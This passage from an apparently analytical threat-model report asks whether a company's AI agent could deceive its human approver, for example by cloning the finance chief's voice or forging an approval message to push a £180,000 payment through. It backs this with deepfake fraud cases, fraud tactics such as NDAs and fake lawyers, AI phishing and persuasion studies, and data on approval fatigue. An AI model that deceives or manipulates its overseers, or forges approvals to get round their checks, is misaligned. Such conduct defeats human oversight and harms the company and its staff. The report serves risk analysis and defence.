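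Some of the gap came from poor tuning. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that adjusting the settings of a simple public image detector raised its accuracy on the same benchmark by 18 percentage points to 81%, close to the best commercial product. But newer reviews still report the same general problem. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a detector with an AUC of about 99% on controlled sets and a score of about 80% on deepfakes collected from the internet. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a later test set of deceptive images on which leading detectors do little better than chance, and another benchmark in which simple changes to picture quality defeat most public detectors.

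Calls add further distortions. Chandra and colleagues found that background noise reduced the accuracy of audio detectors by about 8 percentage points and music by about 18, even after they had trained the detectors on similar material. *RTCFake* (2026) provides a 600-hour collection of speech sent through popular communication platforms to study the effect of real calls. A company that wants to screen its calls should therefore test a detector on recordings from its own phone and meeting systems before relying on it.

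Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. In a hypothetical example, a company receives 10,000 voice messages a year, of which 10 are fake, and its detector flags 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine messages. It would flag 9 fakes and about 500 genuine messages, so fewer than 2% of the flagged messages would be fake. A manager who has investigated fifty false alarms may stop investigating.

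The company can reduce false alarms by checking only messages that ask for a large payment. If there are 200 of these, including all 10 fakes, the detector still flags 9 fakes but only 9 or 10 genuine messages, so about half of the alarms are real. A false alarm also takes little time to resolve if staff respond by briefly calling the supposed sender on a known number.

A 5% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. Firc and colleagues' full system, which combines a detector with random gestures, missed only 2 of 72 fakes but rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11%). Unaided listeners do even worse, as the table shows.

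### What an agent would need

To send the voice message, the agent needs a sample of the finance chief's voice, a cloning tool, perhaps a means of payment, and a channel that reaches the manager. An agent with access to recorded meetings or voicemail already has the sample. Instant cloning costs as little as $5 a month, according to Barrington and colleagues. An agent that can install software on a suitable computer might not need an account, because some good voice models are free to download. Players in Müller and Choong's game caught only 66% of the fakes made by the type of model that now dominates among the free ones.

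A live call also requires a phone number or a meeting link. Live video requires a graphics card, a virtual camera and a system that can generate the whole face. Each of these is another account or permission the company can withhold.

A voice service can check whether a customer is allowed to clone someone's voice, but some checks are easy to pass. If the service asks the customer to confirm that the speaker has agreed, an agent can lie. If it asks the speaker to read out a new sentence, an agent trying to clone a finance chief's voice would need the finance chief to take part, or would need another convincing clone. Blocking clones of famous voices would not protect an ordinary finance chief.

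Two cases suggest that ElevenLabs's checks on voice cloning were weak in 2024. Barrington and colleagues report that in January, a man paid $150 by a political consultant used the company's service to clone President Biden's voice for calls telling people not to vote. Later that year, Lavan and colleagues used its instant service to clone 40 people's voices from an existing speech database, so the service evidently did not require the speakers to be present. Phone companies and payment providers may apply their own identity checks.

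Some evidence suggests that agents can put such tools together. NDTV reported an account by Alex Finn, who runs an AI content company, that Finn's OpenClaw agent obtained a phone number overnight, connected itself to a ChatGPT voice service and called in the morning. *Agents Unleashed* presents this as the user's claim, and it is unclear which accounts and permissions the agent already had. The agent also called under its own name, so it did not impersonate anyone. In a smaller example from Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, an agent downloaded transcription software to handle voice memos that a reporter had forwarded.

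Researchers have also built an agent for simulated scam calls (*ScamAgents*, 2025). It plans a conversation over several turns, adapts its persona and generates speech as it goes. The system shows that these abilities can work together, but people combined them and gave the agent the goal of deceiving.

None of these agents cloned a particular person's voice on its own initiative. Finn's account, if accurate, suggests that an agent with the right permissions could carry out the technical steps. It may not need a phone number to deliver a recorded message, since an agent that can post in the company's chat can attach an audio file there. But the message would come from the agent's own account, so the agent would have to explain why it was passing on a recording from the finance chief.

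## What do the documented deepfake executive frauds show?

Criminals have already obtained payments by methods much like the agent's in the payments example. In the best-known case, the British engineering firm Arup lost HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) in January 2024. The faked video in that case was simpler than many accounts suggest, and criminals were still using similar material two years later.

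### The Arup fraud

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee at Arup's Hong Kong office received a message in the name of the company's Britain-based chief financial officer. Kong's *‘Everyone looked real’* reports that the message asked for a secret transaction and looked like phishing. The employee had doubts but accepted an invitation to a video call.

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes an encrypted meeting with four to six members of staff. Everyone on the call except the employee was fake. China Daily (2024) reported that seeing the finance chief and several colleagues eased the employee's suspicions. The fake finance chief spent most of the call giving transfer instructions and ended it in a hurry.

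Within a week, the employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2024), reported that the employee realised what had happened only after speaking to head office. The whole sum was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January. Arup was publicly identified as the victim in May, when it confirmed to Fortune (2024) that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

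The transfers averaged more than HK$13 million each. A call to the real finance chief before any one of them would probably have ended the fraud. If Arup required a second person to approve payments of that size, that person did not stop them.

Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, calls the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025). The criminals did not break into any of Arup's computers. An employee who was able to make the payments made them, so the payment system had no false credentials to detect. The £180,000 in the payments example leaves the company in the same way.

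### Could the fake colleagues answer questions?

Acting senior superintendent Baron Chan of the Hong Kong police told reporters that the criminals had probably downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported him as saying that the videos involved no dialogue with the employee. Some retellings, such as *The $25 Million Deepfake*, instead describe a live video conference. That would have been much harder to fake, because the software would have had to generate several faces and voices at once and respond to whatever the employee said.

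The fullest official account is *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong government's June 2024 written reply to legislators. It describes a pre-recorded meeting in which the employee and the criminals did not interact. After giving the instructions, the criminals ended the meeting under a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant messaging. Investigators reconstructed the call afterwards, but they gave the same account in February and June, and the popular version is very probably wrong. It is less clear how the criminals handled the one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff that The Standard also mentions.

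An employee might well fail to notice that nobody on such a call can answer questions. Senior inspector Tyler Chan told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates tend not to interrupt them. The fraudsters then say they are very busy and leave before the victim can ask for clarification. Many employees have sat through real meetings in which a senior manager talked and then left, so the call may not seem strange to them.

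The difficulty of faking live video therefore offers less protection than it might seem to, because the Arup method needs only a recording and some typed messages, and agents are best at producing text. An agent with access to a company's recorded meetings would also have better material than the public footage the criminals used.

After the fraud, Greig tried out of curiosity to make a live deepfake of himself. It took about 45 minutes with open-source software and "wasn't particularly convincing". Live fakes have improved, but criminals may have little reason to use them while recordings still work.

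### Later frauds and failed attempts

On 20 May 2024, an employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp message from a supposed finance chief in Britain. They had a video call of nearly 30 minutes, and the employee transferred nearly HK$4 million. Police believe the criminals again altered public videos and played them during the call, according to the Hong Kong government.

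A case in Singapore in March 2025 ended better for the company, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). On 24 March, someone posing as the chief financial officer of a multinational company contacted its finance director on WhatsApp about a restructuring. A supposed lawyer then phoned to stress confidentiality, and the director signed a non-disclosure agreement. The criminals had arranged a video call for 26 March but moved it to the 25th, which left the director less time to ask around. The company's chief executive appeared to be on the call. The next day the director sent US$499,000.

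On 27 March, the criminals asked for another US$1.4 million. The director became suspicious and alerted the bank, which told the police. Most of the US$499,000 had already moved to accounts in Hong Kong, where police withheld it on 28 March. The criminals might have kept the money if they had not asked for more.

The largest known scheme of this kind is still before the courts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges on 5 November over frauds that allegedly took $129 million from companies. The announcement calls the technology "super intelligence" but, as Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) notes, does not name the tools. Prosecutors say that between 2024 and 2026 the group imitated the voices or images of executives and of lawyers at major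 firms. Police arrested the three men in Spain and Britain, and US extradition requests are pending. No court has convicted them on these charges, which lawyers for one of them deny, according to Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*.

*Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one of the alleged attempts, which failed. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank received an email that appeared to come from the chief executive. It arrived through an electronic signature service with a non-disclosure agreement attached and named an outside lawyer to call. The group wanted about $2.85 million. The employee authorised a transfer, but the bank's back office stopped it.

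In May 2026, criminals in Singapore impersonated the prime minister. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a victim who received a WhatsApp message and an email in the name of the Secretary to the Cabinet. The email asked for urgent funding connected with the situation in the Straits of Hormuz and came with a letter of guarantee bearing the prime minister's signature. The victim signed a non-disclosure agreement, joined a Zoom call and later transferred at least S$4.9 million. The victim realised it was a scam only after contacting the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

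Police obtained footage of the call, which appeared to show many participants, including Singapore's president, Canada's foreign minister and supposed representatives of the investment company BlackRock. The fake prime minister's closing remarks acknowledged the victim's attendance. But the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) lists signs that the criminals had again laid false speech over pre-recorded video. The speakers' lips did not match the words, and all the speech came through one account. A recording can therefore seem personal if the people who make it know in advance who will watch it.

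Fraudsters targeted companies this way before the Arup case. PurePC's *Klonowanie głosu w przestępczości wymierzonej w firmy* (2026) ("Voice cloning in crime against companies") covers cases from 2019 onwards, including attempts on the carmaker Ferrari and the advertising group WPP. The Ferrari attempt reportedly failed in 2024 when an executive asked the caller about a book that the real chief executive had recommended.

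| Case | Whom the criminals imitated | First contact | Sum | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, January 2024 | Finance chief and colleagues | Email | HK$200 million | The employee spoke to head office after paying |
| Hong Kong trading company, May 2024 | Finance chief | WhatsApp | Nearly HK$4 million | The employee paid |
| New York investment bank, October 2024 (alleged) | Chief executive and a lawyer | Email through a signature service | About US$2.85 million sought | The back office stopped the transfer |
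| Multinational in Singapore, March 2025 | Finance chief, chief executive and a lawyer | WhatsApp | US$499,000 | A second request raised the alarm, and police withheld the money |
| Singapore officials, May 2026 | Prime minister, other officials and a lawyer | WhatsApp and email | At least S$4.9 million | The victim contacted the real official after paying |

### Why the victims paid

In all five cases, the criminals impersonated someone the victim would normally obey or want to help, and they chose every channel of communication. At Arup, the employee doubted the first message and might have phoned the finance chief on a known number. The criminals offered a video call instead, and the employee took the familiar faces as confirmation. The fake video helped the criminals mainly by replacing a real check with one they controlled.

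Secrecy made it harder for victims to consult anyone else. A non-disclosure agreement appears in three of the five cases, and it gives an honest employee a reason not to mention the payment to colleagues. Brinsa reports that the alleged US group had a handwritten script for its fake lawyer. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed the agreement, the lawyer was to reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet, which would make asking a colleague feel like disobedience.

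The fake lawyer seems to be a common part of the method. A real chief executive would not spend an afternoon explaining bank details to someone in accounts, but a lawyer might. The employee can also raise any doubts with the lawyer, who sounds independent of the chief executive but is part of the fraud. The handwritten script suggests that a person spoke on those calls, perhaps through voice-changing software, whereas an AI agent would have to hold the conversation itself.

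Urgency also helped the criminals, although the victims usually had more time than they were led to believe. The Arup employee made transfers for up to a week, and the finance director in Singapore paid the day after the video call. Both had time to phone the person who had supposedly given the order. Urgency may work more by making a check seem unnecessary or rude than by preventing it.

In the successful frauds, deceiving one person was enough to get the money sent. At the New York bank, the same deception apparently worked on the employee but not on the back office, which could independently hold the transfer. This case is the clearest evidence here for requiring a second approver, though Brinsa does not say what made the back office suspicious.

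None of these victims avoided a loss by noticing a flaw in the picture or sound. The Singapore victim paid despite visible faults in the footage, which fits with how often people in experiments accept fake videos. The person being impersonated ended two of the frauds, but only after the money had been sent. The finance director in Singapore caught the fraud early enough for police to freeze the money, whereas Arup's employee caught it after a week. Early detection can limit the damage from a bank transfer in this way, but it would not help if an agent had used a forged approval to publish confidential files.

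### What the official figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. According to PPC Land, it is the first edition to report AI-related losses separately. These came to $893 million in 22,364 complaints, out of total losses of $20.9 billion in about a million complaints. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, so most of that money has little to do with fake executives.

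The closest category to the payments example is business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money. AI appears in very few complaints about this fraud.

| 2025 complaints to the FBI | All complaints | All losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
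| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7.1 million |

AI therefore accounts for about 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise and 1% of the losses. If these figures are accurate, criminals seem to rarely need a synthetic voice to impersonate an executive. Around the time of the fake call with Singapore's prime minister, Fintech News Singapore reported that criminals had sought over US$40 million from Singapore companies in two cases of business email compromise. That was several times what the deepfake victim lost. An agent that can only write text could still attempt the most common version of the fraud.

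The AI figures are too unreliable to support much more than that. The FBI applies the label when a complaint refers to AI. This misses victims who never realised that a voice was synthetic, and the report says that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. The label can also include cases in which a victim merely suspected AI, or in which criminals used a chatbot to tidy up an email, so the figures do not isolate voice clones or faked video.

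A rough comparison with the US indictment suggests that the undercount is large. If the alleged $129 million was spread evenly over 2024, 2025 and 2026, that one group took about $43 million a year, more than the $30.3 million the FBI recorded for all business email compromise involving AI in 2025. Some victims were outside the United States and the losses may have been concentrated in one year, but one group's takings should not come close to the national total if that total is nearly complete.

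Many victims also never complain to the FBI. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) summarises an estimate by the Consumer Federation of America that true losses in 2025 were over seven times the reported ones. Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud is $6.3 billion, also about seven times the FBI's figure. If the federation applied the same multiplier to both, its AI estimate has all the weaknesses of the FBI's label and is not separate evidence.

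Hong Kong has recorded few deepfake frauds, but the losses can be large. Police there received three fraud cases related to deepfakes in 2024, according to the Hong Kong government, out of 44,480 scams that year (Ma, *Scam cases up by 11.7% in Hong Kong*). Lo, a reporter at the South China Morning Post, found that online fraud losses rose by 37% in the first five months of 2024 while the number of cases hardly changed. The Arup loss was about a third of that increase. The average online fraud in those months cost about HK$168,000, so Arup lost roughly the same amount as 1,200 average victims combined.

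### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

Kong reported that police publicised the Arup fraud because the loss was so large and Hong Kong had not seen one like it before. This means that the cases people know about are unusually novel or expensive. An employee who deletes a suspicious message has no loss to report, and a company that loses £20,000 may prefer to say nothing. Anyone judging from the published cases would therefore overestimate how often the method works and how much it usually earns.

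The documented cases may also understate how often criminals try. Greig told the World Economic Forum that such frauds happen more often than many people realise, but gave no number. The FBI warned in May 2025 that someone was impersonating senior US officials in a messaging campaign, and said in December that the impersonations were continuing. Such a campaign can involve many attempts for each one that becomes public.

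The US indictment allows a very rough estimate of the success rate. According to Brinsa, prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies. The four losses Heaton lists range from about $4.6 million to $11.5 million and average $6.6 million. At that average, $129 million would mean about 20 victims. But the reported losses are probably among the largest, and an average of $1 million would mean about 130 victims. If "thousands" means 3,000, the group succeeded with between about 0.7% and 4% of its targets. Many of the rest may never have opened the first email, so the rate among people who joined a call was presumably much higher.

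### Would an agent do better or worse than a criminal?

The criminals knew little about their targets. Their email to the New York bank mentioned a deal so vaguely that they could have sent the same message to almost any company. A company's own AI agent would have the details of the pending payment. The criminals in Singapore also had to use WhatsApp and an address at Proton Mail, a public email service, and these outside channels were among the best clues the victims had. An agent might write from the company's own chat system.

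An alleged fraud by insiders at the American subsidiary of a telecommunications company shows how useful such knowledge can be. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the defendants kept an employee's 2020 departure out of the company's records and collected their salary until May 2025. When the defendants finally recorded the departure, the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, so they found someone to pose as the employee. Human resources then asked for a video call, and the defendants arranged for the imposter to use an AI program to look like the former employee.

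These are allegations too, but the case is closer to what a deceptive agent might do than the Arup case is. The defendants used the fake face to pass a check the company had asked for. They needed no deepfake for almost five years because they controlled the record that would have prompted somebody to ask questions. An agent with permission to edit supplier files or approval records could be in a similar position.

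Criminals also have to receive the money, which creates evidence. In the 2025 Singapore case, police traced the payment from an account the criminals controlled to Hong Kong. In the 2026 case, police had already arrested three people over SIM cards connected with earlier attempts. An agent that is only trying to finish its task, however, may send the £180,000 to a real supplier's account, and a bank's check for suspicious recipients would not flag the payment.

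In other respects the agent is worse off than human fraudsters. It runs on systems that its company or a supplier controls, and those systems can record each message it writes and each tool it uses. The company can switch it off within minutes of finding a fake. By contrast, the alleged US group had been operating since 2024 when police made the first arrest in June 2026. But records do not stop a payment unless a person or a program reads them in time, and the banks' records of Arup's 15 transfers did not stop any of them.

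The manager also has more reason to be suspicious than the Arup employee, who received an order that appeared to come from above and had no particular reason to expect a false one. In the payments example, the company requires the manager's approval because it does not want the agent to make large payments alone. If a reassuring message from the finance chief arrives a few minutes after the agent's request stalls, the manager should wonder where it came from. But a manager who thinks of the agent as a bookkeeping program, and does not know it can send such messages, might never suspect it.

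The agent would find it harder to justify secrecy. A merger or a government emergency is a plausible reason to tell nobody about a payment, but a supplier's invoice is not, so the real finance chief might hear of the payment. However, a routine payment may never come up in conversation, and the agent does not need to ask for HK$200 million.

The alleged US group could fail with most companies and still succeed with some because it had thousands of targets. The agent has one manager, or a few, and each failed attempt may lead to an investigation. If its chances were as low as the group's appear to have been, it would usually fail. Its chances are probably higher, since the manager at least reads its requests. The same model may also run in thousands of companies, and if it behaved the same way in all of them, a low success rate could still produce many false approvals.

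## Do AI-written messages persuade people, and would they persuade an overseer?

The agent in the payments example could skip the voice clone and write to the manager, either as the finance chief or in its own name. AI-written emails already get people to click on links, and in text conversations AI systems change people's opinions more than champion debaters do. Approving a payment differs from clicking a link or changing one's mind, so these results apply only partly. The studies of people who supervise agents didn't test persuasion, but they found that supervisors often miss a bad action even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

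### Phishing emails

Spear-phishing is phishing with a message tailored to one recipient. Tailoring used to take a person's time, which limited how many people a criminal could target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues automated the whole process in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Their tool searched the web for each target, wrote a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues, and used it to compose an email. They tested the tool on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, who expected targeted marketing emails and did not know the study was about phishing. They counted an email as successful if the recipient clicked its link.

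Fully automated AI emails and emails written by human experts were each clicked on by 54% of recipients. The rate was 56% for AI emails that a human had helped with and 12% for a control email adapted from ordinary spam.

Each group had only about 25 people, so one click changed the rate by four percentage points. The comparison also gave the AI an advantage, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the tool wrote a new one for each person. People who have signed up for marketing emails about their field also have little reason to distrust such an email.

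A much larger field study followed in August 2026. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing awareness training. The AI system was given only email addresses, which it used to search for public information about each person. The click rate, again the measure of success, was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for AI-personalised emails and 24.2% for emails personalised by humans. Personalising an email with AI cost about three cents.

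The two studies reached different conclusions about whether AI matches a skilled human. In a third, from Brigham Young University, AI-written scams fooled people more often than human-written ones, according to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*. Czybik and colleagues' click rates are probably the best guide to how often people would click in ordinary inboxes, since their sample was much larger. But a company's own agent would know far more about the manager than a web search reveals, and the success of the human-personalised emails suggests that better tailoring could raise the AI's rate a good deal.

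Clicking a link also doesn't mean handing over anything valuable, since some people click out of curiosity and then close the page. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks that argues for counting leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks. Survey answers can be an even weaker guide to real behaviour. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) measured whether people who knew that the messages were simulated said they would open the link.

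### Phone calls

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes ViKing, a system the researchers built to make voice phishing ("vishing") calls without a human operator. It speaks in a ready-made synthetic voice, not a clone of a particular person's. The researchers recruited 240 people online to play employees with access to sensitive information at a fictitious company. A call succeeded if the participant disclosed the information.

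Overall, 52% of participants did, including 77% of those given no warning about such calls and 33% of those given the strongest warning. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

The secrets were invented, so participants lost nothing by giving them away, and some may have thought that helping the caller was part of the role. The researchers caution against applying the rates to the real world. The difference between the groups is more informative. A clear warning cut the caller's success rate by more than half, but a third of the best-warned participants still gave secrets away.

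Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) could not reliably tell AI-generated phishing calls from human ones, but the experiment did not measure whether they would have done what the caller asked. There seems to be no field trial of AI calls comparable to Czybik and colleagues' trial of emails.

Callers can do great damage without AI. In *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, Whittaker describes a 2026 attack on Odido, a Dutch telecoms company. A hacker phoned a customer support worker, captured the worker's login details with a fake web page and stole the personal information of more than six million people. A synthetic voice would have added little to the attack, since the hacker succeeded with their real voice, which Dutch police have released in the hope that someone recognises it.

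### Changing opinions in conversation

Unlike a single phishing email, an agent can answer objections. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems persuade people in conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their first study, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human for about 14 minutes, then rated it again.

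The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points compared with a neutral chat, while random members of the public moved them by 4.7 points. The strongest humans, 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved them by 8.3 points. These debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win cash prizes. In a second study, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still moved opinions by about 4 points less than the AI did.

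The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when researchers limited it to human speed and message length. It normally sent messages of nearly 300 words in under a second, but under these limits it waited about 90 seconds and wrote about 50 words. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell which partners had made things up.

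This limits what an agent gains by posing as the finance chief. In its own name, it can immediately send the manager a page of facts about the supplier. A finance chief who sent a page within a second of each question would look very odd, so the agent would have to write briefly and wait before replying. It would give up the speed and volume that made AI better than the debaters, though it might still argue as well as one of them. But the chief's authority may make a long argument unnecessary.

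Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from about 13 points to 2. This decline matters a great deal to a political campaign, but it matters less when an AI is persuading a manager to approve a payment, because the effect only has to last until the payment goes through.

A chatbot that hides its aim is far less effective. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. After four weeks, the assistant began arguing covertly against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could mention the policy only in passing, and at most once in a relevant conversation. Other participants used an ordinary assistant throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

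Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, and the margin of error included zero. A single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the covert effect was small but detectable, at 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people's answers vary), compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

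The covert assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. Although the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. This explains only part of the gap between the covert assistant and the open conversation. If the assistant had no effect on that 40%, its average effect on the other 60% was 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations, which is only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. Passing remarks are probably less persuasive than an open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect right after it ended, whereas some of the covert remarks were weeks old when their effect was measured.

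Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more generally that the persuasive power seen in studies has not shown up in the real world. That is a fair reason to doubt forecasts about elections, but an approval gate removes one of the main obstacles, because the agent brings up the supplier in its request and does not have to wait for the manager to do so. The exchange is therefore closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. However, Velez and colleagues paid people to converse, whereas the manager can click "refuse" without reading the message.

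### Why an opinion is not an approval

A large shift in opinion may leave a decision unchanged. Suppose the manager approves payments only when at least 90% sure that they are genuine. An agent that raises the manager's confidence from 40% to 60% would not get a payment approved, but one that raises it from 88% to 91% would. We therefore can't infer how many refusals would become approvals from an average shift of 13 points on a policy question.

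A person can also approve something without being convinced. The manager might doubt the supplier but pay because the finance chief said so, or trust the supplier but refuse because there is no purchase order. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A fake order from the finance chief is manipulation. It contains hardly any reasons, so an AI's skill at debating policy is poor evidence of whether the order would work. Phishing experiments and the documented executive frauds are more relevant evidence.

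The other difference is what the person stands to lose.

| Study | What counted as success | What the participant could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Clicking on a link | Nothing obvious |
| Czybik and colleagues | Clicking on a link | Nothing obvious, but in a real university inbox |
| Figueiredo and colleagues | Disclosing sensitive information | Nothing, as the information was invented |
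| Hackenburg and colleagues, policy studies | A change in agreement | Nothing |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donation study | Giving money to charity | Up to £1 |
| Velez and colleagues | A change in support for a policy | Nothing |

The donation study is the only one of these in which people knowingly gave up money. After a conversation with an AI system or a professional fundraiser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than people who had a neutral chat, and those who had talked to a fundraiser gave about 7 pence more. AI can therefore influence actions as well as opinions. But a small donation to charity breaks no rule, whereas a manager who wrongly releases £180,000 may have to explain it to an employer.

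### How carefully do people check an agent's requests?

Much of the data on approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve requests repeatedly stop paying close attention.

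Even an attentive reviewer would have a high approval rate, since most requests are probably harmless. To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped the command only 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

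Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product, which now uses an automated check by default instead of asking the user each time. The testers worked in a test environment where mistakes could not damage anything of their own, and people may be more careful with their own code. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, who caught 13.6%, they would still miss most of them. Nobody tried to persuade the testers to approve the commands.

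The automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 it missed, so having them review what it let through would have stopped few additional commands. A reviewer who saw only a few suspicious requests a day might do better, since the testers had to read everything.

People supervising an everyday assistant were more discriminating. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them.

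One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the unnecessary ones, taking about 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds per decision. Nearly all of them let the agent phone the airport unasked. About a third let it buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old work timesheet or read private messages. Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since a traveller might want a lounge pass, so the 40% doesn't measure only carelessness.

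Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing to always allow each action, always forbid it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the agent's requests to act beyond its task. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison with the first group is not fully randomized. Still, the result is a reason not to treat "the agent will ask first" as a decision about what the agent may do.

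The supervisors in both experiments saw plain descriptions of what the agent was about to do. Problems inside finished work are harder to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills completed tasks with a programming agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests missed. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it and question the agent.

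Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. After most of the failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent on the task was a better sign of success than confidence. Successful participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

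A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. When a task with a hidden defect came directly after one in which the agent's code had openly failed, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When a single task without a defect came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. If the effect is real, one good result was enough to make people less alert, so the accounts manager, who has seen hundreds, may not be alert either.

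### Does training help?

The obvious remedy is to train overseers to recognise deception. The best evidence on this comes from *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), which reports an eight-month trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation sent its staff simulated phishing emails about once a month. Employees who clicked on a link saw one of four kinds of training or, in the control group, just an error page.

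Training reduced the failure rate by only about two percentage points. Having recently completed the compulsory annual security course made no significant difference. The email's content mattered much more, with 1–2% of recipients clicking on the dullest messages and about 30% on the most effective ones.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of employees formally completed the material. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

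About 10% of employees clicked in a typical campaign, but more than 56% clicked at least once over the whole trial. That is close to the 57% expected if every employee had a 10% chance of clicking on each of eight emails (1 − 0.9^8). The clicks were therefore spread across many employees, rather than coming from a small gullible group that the organisation could have identified and retrained. This suggests that a manager who recognises one fake message may still believe a later one.

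The warnings in the ViKing experiment had a much larger effect than this training. Role-play may have exaggerated the effect, but the warnings also came just before the call and concerned exactly what was about to happen. Dissanayake and colleagues' results also suggest that alertness fades quickly. A short note beside the "approve" button, reminding the manager that the agent can send messages in other people's names, might therefore work better than an annual course. But managers may learn to ignore the note if it appears beside every request.

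Software can also look for deception. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, the actual false-alarm rate could easily have been 10%. A fake approval from the finance chief is probably harder to classify than ordinary phishing, because it needs no suspicious link and may read exactly like a real one.

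### Is an overseer harder to persuade than other people?

In some ways the manager is harder to persuade, because they have reason to distrust the agent and can ask for the invoice, read the logs and take a day to think about it. At worst, refusing the request means the supplier gets paid later. The maintainer in the AISI test refused the agent's code with less information.

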